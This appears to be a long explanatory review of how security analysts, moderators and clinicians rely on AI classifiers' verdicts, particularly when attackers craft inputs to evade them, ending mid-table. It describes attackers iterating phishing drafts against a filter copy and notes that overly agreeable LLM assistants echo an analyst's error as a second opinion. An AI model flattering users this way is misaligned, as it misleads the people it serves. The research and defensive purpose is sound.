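# How human reviewers calibrate trust in AI verdicts on adversarially produced inputs

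## What is calibrated trust, and why does an adversary upset it?

Many organisations now use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to classify items before professional reviewers judge them. The system's classification, or verdict, might be malicious or benign, violating or allowed, urgent or routine. A reviewer then makes or confirms the decision. This works well only if reviewers follow the verdicts that are right and overrule the ones that are wrong. They rarely have time to redo the AI's work on every item, so they decide largely by how much they trust it. Calibrated trust is high where the AI is likely to be right and low where it is likely to be wrong.

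Some items come from people who want the decision to be wrong. For example, a phisher may reword an email until the filter lets it through, or a user may respell a slur to get past a platform's block. These adversarially produced inputs are a problem for reviewers' trust as well as for the AI, because reviewers form that trust mostly from ordinary items. Little research examines adversarial inputs and reviewers' trust together. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to mislead an AI model) and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people involved. Most of the evidence on reviewers therefore concerns ordinary AI errors, and it is unclear how far it applies to deliberate attacks.

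### Three review jobs

A security operations centre monitors an organisation's networks for signs of intrusion. Detection software raises alerts, and a first-tier analyst decides whether each one is an attack or a harmless event that matched a rule. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent fourteen months in a large university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant to help analysts investigate alerts. Given a ticket, the assistant queries the logs, looks up outside addresses in threat-intelligence services, traces the internal device to its owner and drafts a report with an assessment, a recommendation and screenshots of the evidence. The analyst can inspect every query behind the draft, add context, rerun the investigation with different instructions, or write the report from scratch. Analysts kept the AI's verdict on 72 of 108 tickets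 from ordinary work, none of which were planted attacks.

Other security tools leave the analyst less to do. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial run for Microsoft in which analysts with access to the AI saw its verdict, a short rationale and a folder holding the email's text, links and screenshots. The commercial product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never spend time on them. Under the instructions for an AI triage agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a "false positive" verdict, which in this field means the alert was harmless, also closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. An attacker needs to fool only the AI when no human reviews what it closes.

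A content moderator decides whether posts break a platform's rules. At Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, AI removes most violating posts automatically. Meta reported in October 2023 that, for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content it acted on before anyone reported it. Human reviewers get the posts that the technology misses or needs more input on, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Each reviewer has a queue, and Meta puts the potentially most harmful posts first. The review tool highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations and explains terms in tooltips, according to Meta's *training review teams*. A moderator may therefore see the AI's verdict only indirectly, through a post's presence and position in the queue and the highlighted words. The moderator labels which policy, if any, the post violates, and Meta's *How technology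 helps prioritize review* explains that these labels train the AI. An adversary who misleads the moderator therefore also corrupts the data behind later verdicts.

In medicine, software can sort cases by urgency, moving a scan with a suspected haemorrhage ahead of routine images, or it can propose a diagnosis. The clinician sees the case and the AI's classification, sometimes with a confidence score or a marked region of the image, and can reach a different conclusion. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and some 15,000 decisions, on material including MRI scans, electrocardiograms and X-rays. Deliberate deception is presumably rarer in medicine than in email, though someone with a financial stake in a diagnosis has a reason to alter an image or a record. Sorting adds another risk, because a clinician may read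 an urgent case correctly but too late if the AI has placed it among the routine ones.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, which in turn influences whether she intends to rely on it. Whether she acts on that intention also depends on circumstances such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time. A moderator with a few seconds per post may accept verdicts she doubts, and a clinician confident in his own judgement may ignore a system he thinks excellent. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people do, a conclusion that Raees and Papangelis (2026)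 reach in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* from a review of 22 experiments.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours with a malfunctioning navigation system until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. More recent work on AI advice defines these errors case by case, with over-reliance meaning accepting a wrong verdict and under-reliance meaning rejecting or ignoring a correct one.

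Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were true attacks. If a detector there caught 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless alerts, about one flag in 211 would be real. According to the survey, analysts under such a load skim by severity score, suppress whole classes of alert and rely too heavily on the tool's own ranking. False alarms can therefore lead to both disuse of individual flags and misuse of the ranking, and that misuse helps an attacker whose activity gets a low score.

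Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, such as blocking a harmless server because the AI called it malicious. It also leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, such as never looking at an intrusion that the AI left unflagged. An explicit but wrong "benign" verdict fits both categories, since the analyst both follows advice and fails to act. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from the experiments to that date that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They explained it mainly in terms of attention. A closely related lapse, complacency, appears when several tasks compete for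 the operator's attention, as they usually do for an analyst with a long queue.

Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the system's performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A security analyst with high functional specificity might trust an email filter on infected attachments but doubt it on fake login pages. With high temporal specificity, she might also trust it less this week than last.

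An adversary does the most harm to the specificity of trust. Ordinary errors are scattered over many kinds of item, so a reviewer can manage tolerably with a single overall level of trust. An attacker looks for the one kind of item on which the AI is weak and sends that kind, while the AI performs as before on everything else. The reviewer's overall trust may still fit the AI's overall performance quite well, but it no longer fits the AI's performance on the attacker's items.

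### Measuring reliance

Experimenters usually measure reliance with two fractions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment in which people solved logic problems with AI advice, reports both and calls one of them the agreement fraction.

Reliance fraction = final decisions that match the verdict ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the verdict ÷ decisions where the first judgement differed from it

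The switch fraction requires participants to judge each item alone, then see the AI's verdict and decide whether to revise. It exists because the reliance fraction counts coincidental agreement as reliance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants were right 65% of the time by themselves and the AI was right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy who ignored the AI in a two-way choice would still match it on 57.5% of items (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25). The switch fraction excludes those agreements and counts only deliberate changes of mind, so the experimenters regarded it as the stricter measure.

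Neither the reliance fraction nor the switch fraction shows whether trust is well calibrated. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 items as harmful or harmless with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Ana accepts the 80 right verdicts and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts all 20 wrong verdicts and 60 right ones, and rejects the other 20 right ones. Both have a reliance fraction of 80%, yet Ana makes no mistakes and Ben makes 40. Likewise, if both first disagreed with the AI on 20 items and then switched to its answer on 10, both would have a switch fraction of 50%, whether the switches corrected mistakes or introduced them.

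The remedy is to count right and wrong verdicts separately:

Over-reliance rate = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all wrong verdicts

Under-reliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts

Ana's over-reliance and under-reliance rates are both zero. Ben's are 100% and 25%, respectively. Some studies, such as *Adjust for Trust* (2025), compute these rates only over items where the person initially disagreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* uses two related measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's verdict when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI's verdict is wrong.

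Measures that count only cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagree leave out an important adversarial case, in which an input deceives both. Suppose an email deceives both the filter and the analyst, so that her first judgement, the filter's verdict and her final decision are all "benign". Raees and Papangelis lay out all eight combinations of right and wrong first judgement, verdict and final decision. The older way of counting treats this one as over-reliance, while the measures based on initial disagreement give it no label. Leaving it out is reasonable because the verdict did not change her mind. But a study that reports only those measures could show excellent reliance on inputs that deceived both the filter and the analysts.

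Workplaces pose a different difficulty because an analyst usually opens a ticket with the verdict already attached, so nobody records what she would have thought without it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, by contrast, people judged before seeing the advice, and in 20 of the 22 the participants were laypeople or crowd workers. In the university study, 72 of 108 tickets give a reliance fraction of 67%, but there is no switch fraction to compare it with. Banstola and colleagues also warn that the analysts had read the AI's reasoning and so were not independent judges of its accuracy. The figure measures how often analysts and the AI agreed, and gives little evidence of who was right. Campagner and colleagues call agreement and switch rates insufficient for the same general reason. Agreement reached 81% in their clinical data, while the AI's effect on the quality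 of decisions varied widely between kinds of task.

### Confidence depends on the mix of inputs

Many systems attach a confidence score to each verdict, which could help a reviewer decide when to doubt it. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are correct, so that nine in ten verdicts with a score of 90% are right. Experiments like the one by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues can test whether people use such scores well, but even a reviewer who does is limited by how the scores were calibrated. Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the system, so a match measured on one mix of inputs may not hold for another.

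The dependence is easy to see in the formula for a wrong "benign" verdict. Let *p* be the base rate of malicious items, *m* the share of malicious items that the AI misses, and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Then:

Share of "benign" verdicts that are wrong = *pm* ÷ [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The proportion of attacks in test sets is often very different from that in real traffic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) mentions a test set with 40% attacks. With *m* at 5% and *f* at 2%, a "malicious" verdict on such a set would be right 97% of the time. For the same detector in a mailbox where 1% of emails are malicious, the figure would be 32%.

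Bono's trial handled this more carefully than most, because analysts read a separate accuracy figure for each verdict. The agent's malicious verdicts were 80% correct and its non-malicious verdicts 95% correct. Those figures fitted the trial's queues, in which five of every 25 emails (20%) were malicious. In Microsoft's live sample, 11.88% were malicious. At that base rate, with the same rates of misses and false alarms, about 68% of the malicious verdicts and 97% of the non-malicious verdicts would have been correct.

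An adversary can change two of the three quantities at will. Sending more attacks raises *p*, and choosing attacks that the AI handles badly raises *m*. In the limiting case, an attacker tests drafts against a copy of the filter and sends only those that pass. Every email she sends then gets a "benign" verdict, perhaps a confident one. The verdict therefore carries no information for her emails, even though the score may have been well calibrated on last month's mail.

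Some scores lack even that foundation. The triage agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* is a language model instructed to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, and to use 0.5 to 0.7 when the evidence is thin. That rule is sensible for writing reports, but the resulting score is a rating of the evidence, and someone would still have to check how often verdicts scored 0.8 are right. An attacker who can plant reassuring evidence might well raise the score.

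People also rely on base rates. In the university study, the AI called 15 tickets about connections through Cloudflare tunnels uncertain, and analysts closed them as benign. These tunnels expose a private machine to the internet, and the analysts knew that students routinely set them up. That knowledge probably made them better than the AI at judging ordinary traffic, but it would also make a tunnel a good place for an intruder to hide.

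### One hundred malicious emails

A made-up example shows how little of this the reviewer sees. A company receives 10,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter misses 5 of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless ones, so it makes 203 errors and is 97.97% accurate. The attackers then adapt, and the filter misses 60 of their next 100 emails while still wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

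| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails missed | 5 | 60 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 198 | 198 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.97% | 97.42% |
| "Benign" verdicts that are wrong | 5 of 9,707 (0.05%) | 60 of 9,762 (0.61%) |
| "Malicious" verdicts that are right | 95 of 293 (32%) | 40 of 238 (17%) |

Accuracy falls by about half a percentage point while a "benign" verdict becomes twelve times as likely to be wrong. Accuracy changes so little because most of the emails are harmless. Erbacher objects to using accuracy as a measure in security because it gives a correctly ignored harmless item the same weight as a detected attack. A filter that passed every email would score 99% here, higher than the real filter's best accuracy.

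A reviewer who learns from overall accuracy would hardly notice the change. If she found out the true answer for 500 random emails, she should expect about 10 errors before the attackers adapt and 13 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If she checked 500 "benign" verdicts instead, she should expect none or perhaps one error before and about three after, which is why random audits of closed items are useful. Without them, she may see none of these errors, only a shorter queue of 238 flagged emails instead of 293. Fan and colleagues argue that attacks on an AI limit themselves because people who observe its errors soon stop relying on it. But this depends on people seeing the errors, and a phishing email that got through may be discovered months later, in another department, or never.

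The filter's errors do damage only if the reviewer fails to correct them. Fan and colleagues describe an attack that fools the model as only halfway successful. Let *M* be the number of malicious emails the filter misses and *q* the chance that the reviewer overturns any one of those verdicts. If she never clears an email that the filter rightly flagged, the number of attacks that get through is *M* × (1 − *q*).

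| Reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong "benign" verdict | Attacks missed before | Attacks missed after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 60 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 80% | 1 | 12 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 3 |

A reviewer who catches four in five of the filter's misses is doing very well, but she still lets through 12 attacks, more than twice the 5 that the filter alone let through before. To keep the total at 5, she would have to catch about 92% of the misses. She must also avoid dismissing flags out of habit. Five in six flags are now false alarms, up from two in three, and every real attack she dismisses adds to the total.

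Her *q* is unlikely to be anywhere near 92%. It is the product of the chances that she sees the email, examines it properly and recognises it as an attack. If the system closes "benign" items automatically, she sees none of them, and all 60 attacks get through. If she opens a tenth of them and recognises 80% of the attacks she opens, *q* is 8% and about 55 get through. Opening all 9,762 "benign" emails is hardly practical, because it would take more than 800 hours at 12 items an hour, the rate Erbacher uses for security alerts.

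The reviewer had also learned from experience not to check "benign" verdicts. Before the attackers adapted, about one in 1,900 was wrong, so even a diligent reviewer would almost never have found an error, and it was reasonable, given that evidence, to stop checking. She may also be less likely now to recognize an attack when she does check. The attackers wrote the 60 emails that now pass the filter to look harmless, and some of what deceives a filter, such as a plausible sender or an ordinary request, also deceives people.

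## What do security analysts do when the automated verdict is wrong?

Bono ran a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent to measure how often professional analysts overturn a wrong verdict. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught 54% of the phishing emails that carried a wrong "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who worked without AI caught 83% of the same kind of email. Evidence this close to real work is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on alert screening and found that only a small subset of 87 core studies had results from production or the field.

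### A trial with planted errors

Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 analysts from outside the company and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order and had no AI. The AI group (56) saw the agent's verdict and rationale for each email, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The hidden-AI group (59) had the same ordering but saw no verdicts or rationales and did not know an AI was involved.

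The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. Bono therefore had to create errors for the analysts to catch. To make a false negative, he took a phishing email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and replaced its rationale with one that the agent had written for a harmless email of the same type. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the rationale for a real email from Microsoft 365. He made false positives by changing the verdicts on harmless emails. For both kinds of error, he made sure that nothing in the false rationale obviously conflicted with the email. This gave him ten false negatives and five false positives to draw on.

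Each analyst judged 25 emails. The verdicts were correct for four phishing emails and 19 harmless ones, and the other two were planted errors, one false negative and one false positive. In the AI and hidden-AI groups, the false positive was among the first five emails and the false negative among the last 20. Bono had told the AI group that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% accurate, which matches the one error in those 20 emails.

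Analysts marked each email malicious or not malicious and could not go back. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Their pay depended on their combined rank for accuracy and speed, and ranged from $35 for an honest effort outside the top 30% to $85 for the top 10%. An analyst who thoroughly checked every "not malicious" verdict might be more accurate but would be slower.

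| Type of email | AI group correct | Control group correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, AI verdict right | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, AI verdict right | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Phishing, AI verdict wrong (planted false negative) | 54% | 83% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, AI verdict wrong (planted false positive) | 46% | 52% | 0.568 |

Each analyst saw only one planted false negative, so the most important row of the table is based on about 26 misses among the 56 analysts in the AI group and 9 among the 52 in the other group. The difference in miss rates is still too large to put down to chance, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points.

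The result for false positives is much less certain. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, because the AI group accepted the wrong ones about as often as the control group misjudged the same kind of email unaided. But the same rough calculation gives an interval from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The control group also called 35% of the other harmless emails malicious, so these analysts tended to suspect harmless mail even without an AI.

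Across the whole queue, both groups found about four of the five phishing emails. The AI group did slightly better on the four that the AI had flagged and much worse on the one it had missed. The AI mainly helped analysts mark fewer harmless emails as phishing, about three per queue instead of seven. Under the trial's scoring, the AI group would average about 33 points out of 40 and the control group about 29.

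That advantage depends on the agent missing only one phishing email in five. Suppose attackers adapt so that the agent misses four in five, but analysts keep treating its verdicts as they did in the trial. The AI group would then find about three of the five phishing emails, while the control group would still find about four. The AI group would also lose its lead in points, even though it would still make fewer mistakes on harmless mail.

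### Where the analysts' time went

The AI group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and 1.8 minutes on each harmless one, compared with 2.4. (The published table gives these times in seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder of screenshots, so they are read here as minutes.) Only the difference for malicious emails was statistically significant. Total time was similar, at 50.5 and 56.9 minutes, so the analysts seem to have shifted their attention towards the emails the agent had flagged.

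This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias as a matter of attention, but analysts may instead have read the planted false negative carefully and found the rationale convincing. Bono does not report the time they spent on it separately, so the trial cannot show whether they skimmed it or were persuaded by it. Giving analysts a reason to look would address skimming, but those who looked and were persuaded would need better evidence.

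The order of the queue may also have contributed. After the first five emails, the AI group reviewed 20 emails, only one of them malicious, and a long run of harmless mail could make anyone less vigilant. The control group's phishing emails were scattered at random. The hidden-AI group had the same long run without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much of the 29-point difference came from the ordering, but Bono reports results on the planted errors only for the AI and control groups.

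He uses the hidden-AI group to explain the productivity gain instead. His main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group. This assumes that the agent makes no errors, as it made none on the original 93 emails, and that analysts never open emails it labels harmless. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and rationales account for the rest. If 20% of the mail is malicious, as in the trial, and the agent misses one phishing email in five, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

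Bono argues from the analysts' deference that "not malicious" emails should be closed automatically, as the product already does. Since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, he says, having them review the emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. At 1.8 minutes each, the last 20 emails took each analyst 36 minutes. Each analyst found about half a phishing email among them on average, so each extra catch took more than an hour. But the added protection was not negligible. The AI group found about 81% of the phishing emails when it reviewed the whole queue, compared with Bono's estimate of 70% for the same analysts with automatic closing.

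### Altered verdicts on ordinary phishing

The agent had recognised every planted false negative as phishing before Bono changed its verdict, and the control group recognised these emails as often as it did the other phishing emails. The warning signs were therefore present for an analyst who looked. Emails written to pass the filter would show fewer warning signs, so analysts would probably miss more of these emails, with or without AI.

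The rationales were also unlike those a real evasion would produce. An agent fooled by an attacker's email writes its rationale about that email, and may cite a forged invoice number or a plausible sender as evidence. Such a rationale could well persuade an analyst more than a generic one borrowed from another email. But a real mistake might also come with a hesitant or thin rationale that puts the analyst on guard, and Bono's swap removed any such clue. The 46% miss rate is good evidence that a wrong verdict can suppress a detection the analyst would otherwise have made, but it is a poor estimate of how many purpose-built emails would get through.

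Experience did not obviously help in this task. Analysts with less than a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than their seniors did, which Bono attributes to the junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported mail. This comparison covers phishing emails in general, not the planted errors, so it does not show that novices are better at resisting wrong verdicts.

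### When most alarms are false

An intrusion detection system makes the opposite error far more often, raising alarms about harmless activity. Layman and Roden (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects the people who sort them in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited volunteers at one university through computing mailing lists, the security office and security courses. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities in less time than a person could travel between them. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other 26. Nobody told them how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

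The alarms came from a simulated set that *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) based on real cases at the university. One true alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers. One false alarm showed logins from Miami and London within an hour, but the Miami login came from a phone that was contacting its home network while its owner travelled. Participants had a guide with travel times and common innocent explanations, and they either escalated each alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it.

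Median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real attacks, was 80% in the group with a 50% false-alarm rate and 33% in the group with an 86% rate. The 86% group also took 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. The share of real attacks that participants escalated did not differ significantly, with medians of 83% and 86%. Layman and Roden conclude that a system with a false-alarm rate of "only" 50% would make analysts considerably more accurate.

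However, precision fell mostly because the 86% group had more false alarms to get wrong. Its participants were apparently no worse at recognising them. The two groups judged almost the same share of alarms correctly, 75% and 76% on average. Those averages imply that the 50% group wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms it saw, and the 86% group about 23%. If the 50% group had kept the same error rates but faced seven real alarms and 43 false ones, its precision would have been about 31%.

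The extra time is harder to dismiss, since both groups judged the same number of alarms. Layman and Roden suggest that people check more when a system is unreliable, or that participants who saw only seven real attacks never learned what one looked like. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. This is almost the reverse of what happened to harmless-looking mail in the phishing trial, where the AI had given analysts a reason to relax. In this study, every item arrived with a warning.

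A session of under an hour is a weak test of whether false alarms eventually make people stop caring, and many real systems have false alarm rates above 86%. Layman and Roden point to an email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people detected fewer attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Their own experiment had only seven real alarms per person, so it could also have missed a moderate effect. The group with an 86% false alarm rate escalated 69% of the real alarms on average, and the 50% group escalated 78%.

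Accuracy also varied widely between alarms. Roden and Layman found that nearly everyone judged certain alarms correctly, but only 16% of the 86% group were right about the hardest one. None of these alarms was designed to deceive, but an attacker could favour the kinds of activity that people misjudge.

### Right decisions without the right reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, studied how well working analysts judge alarms without AI advice. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six real alarms from that centre, all weeks old. The analysts used their normal tools and had about five minutes per alarm to say whether it was true or false and explain why. The researchers did not allow AI, which the centre did not use anyway.

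The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). An alarm is an automated verdict, and four of the six were false, so much of this score measures how well analysts reject a wrong verdict. They rejected the false alarms in 41 of 48 decisions. On the two real threats, they were right in 19 of 24, with four wrong answers and one blank. One of the four alarms counted as false is described as a true alarm in a footnote to the paper, so its classification is doubtful.

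Their explanations were much worse. Only 22 of the 57 explanations for correct decisions (39%) identified the actual cause. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal. In a case of real malware communication, some explanations just repeated the name of the alert or copied the monitoring tool's output. More experienced or more confident analysts did not give better explanations. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

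A bare alarm comes with little explanation, so an analyst may dismiss it simply because the traffic looks normal to her. An AI agent gives a fluent rationale that cites particular facts. To reject it with good reason, she has to find which fact is false or what evidence the agent overlooked. An analyst who usually decides by familiarity may feel that something is wrong but be unable to say what, which makes her judgment hard to defend to a colleague or a customer. Familiarity also doesn't help her detect an intruder who hides in routine traffic, as with the Cloudflare tunnels.

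Analysts who explain a true alarm by repeating the tool's own output may have checked the evidence and written a lazy explanation, or they may have had no reason of their own to believe the alarm. In the second case, their agreement adds little protection, because they would probably have agreed with the tool even if it had been wrong.

The study does not show how these analysts would treat a wrong AI verdict, and the 39% should be read with caution because the scoring was strict. An explanation such as "everything is normal" did not count, and no explanation counted as valid if the decision was wrong. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly, and most analysts said they had too little time. A correct intuition is also useful even if the analyst can't explain it. The three best performers compared several fields in the logs, checked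 them against the centre's database of devices and looked for related events, all of which would help an analyst catch a wrong verdict. The weakest tended to settle on one indicator, and one of them finished in 18 of the 30 minutes and expressed high confidence. Later sections discuss whether explanations and confidence scores from the AI encourage analysts to make these checks or replace them.

### Wrong advice from language models

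Most of the remaining experiments used people who were not analysts. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 489 members of the public online, who judged emails with and without guidance. Some received generic tips, some accurate advice about the particular email, and some similar advice with occasional errors. Saka's own summary, *Phishing User Guidance*, describes these errors as the sort an AI system might make. Specific advice helped people more than generic tips, but errors in it sometimes misled them and made them less accurate. The advice drew on features of the email itself, which is a weakness under attack because the sender chooses many of those features.

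The same mixture of help and harm appears when people consult a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security tasks to two groups of master's students, 11 without an LLM and 10 who could use any they liked. The LLM group did better on the easy tasks. One legitimate email was correctly identified by 88% of the students with an LLM and 18% of those without.

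In one hard task, students matched defences to types of threat. Those with an LLM often chose redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks that exploit an unknown flaw, though it does little to stop them. They also did poorly on a question whose answer was to share threat intelligence with other organisations. Pekaric and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's guidance, but the groups were so small that some of the errors could equally have been the students' own.

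Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, recorded people's conversations with an LLM as 34 of them tried to identify phishing emails and 24 tried to identify intrusions in network data. None was a professional analyst. They worked first alone and then with the LLM, though the order was sometimes reversed in the phishing task. With the LLM, people mistook fewer legitimate emails for phishing and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted its suggestions more readily when the wording was definite, whether or not the suggestions were right. The effect may differ with current models, since the study used Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the network data, both now far behind the best.

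Their set-up also shows how much a model's instructions can matter. In pilot tests, overly agreeable models tended to bias participants' decisions, so Tariq and colleagues told the assistants to stay independent. Agreeableness is particularly dangerous with deceptive inputs. If an email has already fooled an analyst and she asks a compliant assistant to confirm that it is harmless, the assistant repeats her mistake as if it were a second opinion. The researchers also told the assistant for network data to treat every event as potentially malicious unless the evidence convincingly proved otherwise, which may partly explain why people missed fewer intrusions with its help.

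EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) studied reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. When an LLM confidently suggested a vulnerability that did not exist, the experts often pursued it. This makes the phishing trial's result on false positives less reassuring, though the tasks differ. A phishing analyst can dismiss a false alarm within minutes if the email's links and sender are legitimate, but proving that a large program lacks a particular flaw may take much longer.

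### Analysts say that they verify

Security workers sound sceptical of AI when they discuss it among themselves. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 58 opinions on the reliability of LLM tools, 55 were negative. Of the opinions on letting the tools act alone, 41 were negative and 6 were positive, and only five posts described handing whole classes of routine task to a fully autonomous system. One analyst described their team's policy as "trust but verify".

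In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) report a survey of 720 analysts, who preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and had little appetite for anything in between. Reviewing an AI's verdict combines the two, so if the survey is representative, many analysts are being asked to do the kind of work they like least. They may be tempted to make the task entirely human by ignoring the verdict, or fully automated by accepting it without a check.

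Records of actual use partly support this caution. *AI helps cybersecurity analysts focus on complex threats, study shows* (Knowles, 2025) reports that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked ChatGPT just over 3,000 questions in ten months, about seven per analyst per month. Most of the questions concerned routine, lower-risk work such as interpreting an alert or editing text. But these analysts chose when to consult the AI, whereas participants in the phishing trial were shown a verdict whether they wanted it or not, and nearly half of them missed the attack it labeled harmless.

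The Reddit posters and the trial's analysts are different people, and nobody verified that the posters work in security. Still, their remarks suggest how analysts can be sincerely cautious about AI and still rely on it too much. The posters mainly object to letting an AI take action on its own, such as disabling an account or isolating a machine. Many users of the same forums welcome its help in clearing away false alarms, and Nath and colleagues counted 18 posts that praised it for this. One poster's team let an LLM assess its noisy, low-impact alerts and passed only the outliers to a person. Accepting a "benign" verdict hardly feels like delegating a decision, because no action follows, but it is the verdict an attacker wants the analyst to accept.

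## What do content moderators and fact-checkers do with an AI's judgement?

Very little of the experimental evidence on this question comes from professional moderators. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested moderators during their shifts, but the headlines carried no AI verdict. The experiments that did include AI verdicts used university students or members of the public who signed up online. These participants had no training in a platform's rules and no daily quota, so their habits may differ from a moderator's. They sometimes ignored correct AI verdicts and sometimes followed incorrect ones.

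### Overruling a confident AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied how people use AI predictions to check facts. In July 2024 they recruited 1,501 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The screen showed a link to a Google search and an estimate of the probability that the statement was true from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Participants gave their own probability and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly, and accurate answers also raised their chance of winning $20.

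The researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities to match how often the statements were true, and told participants so. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the AI (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when its probability was 50%, getting 62% right because they knew something about the subject or looked it up. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

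Participants also put less effort into statements where the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true, and they consulted outside sources less often. Yet they still overruled the AI too often, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this combination to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated certainly false, 29% were true, and people who had not consulted an outside source were especially badly calibrated. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1.

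In September 2024 they tested five ways of dividing the work on 2,000 new participants, also from Prolific.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
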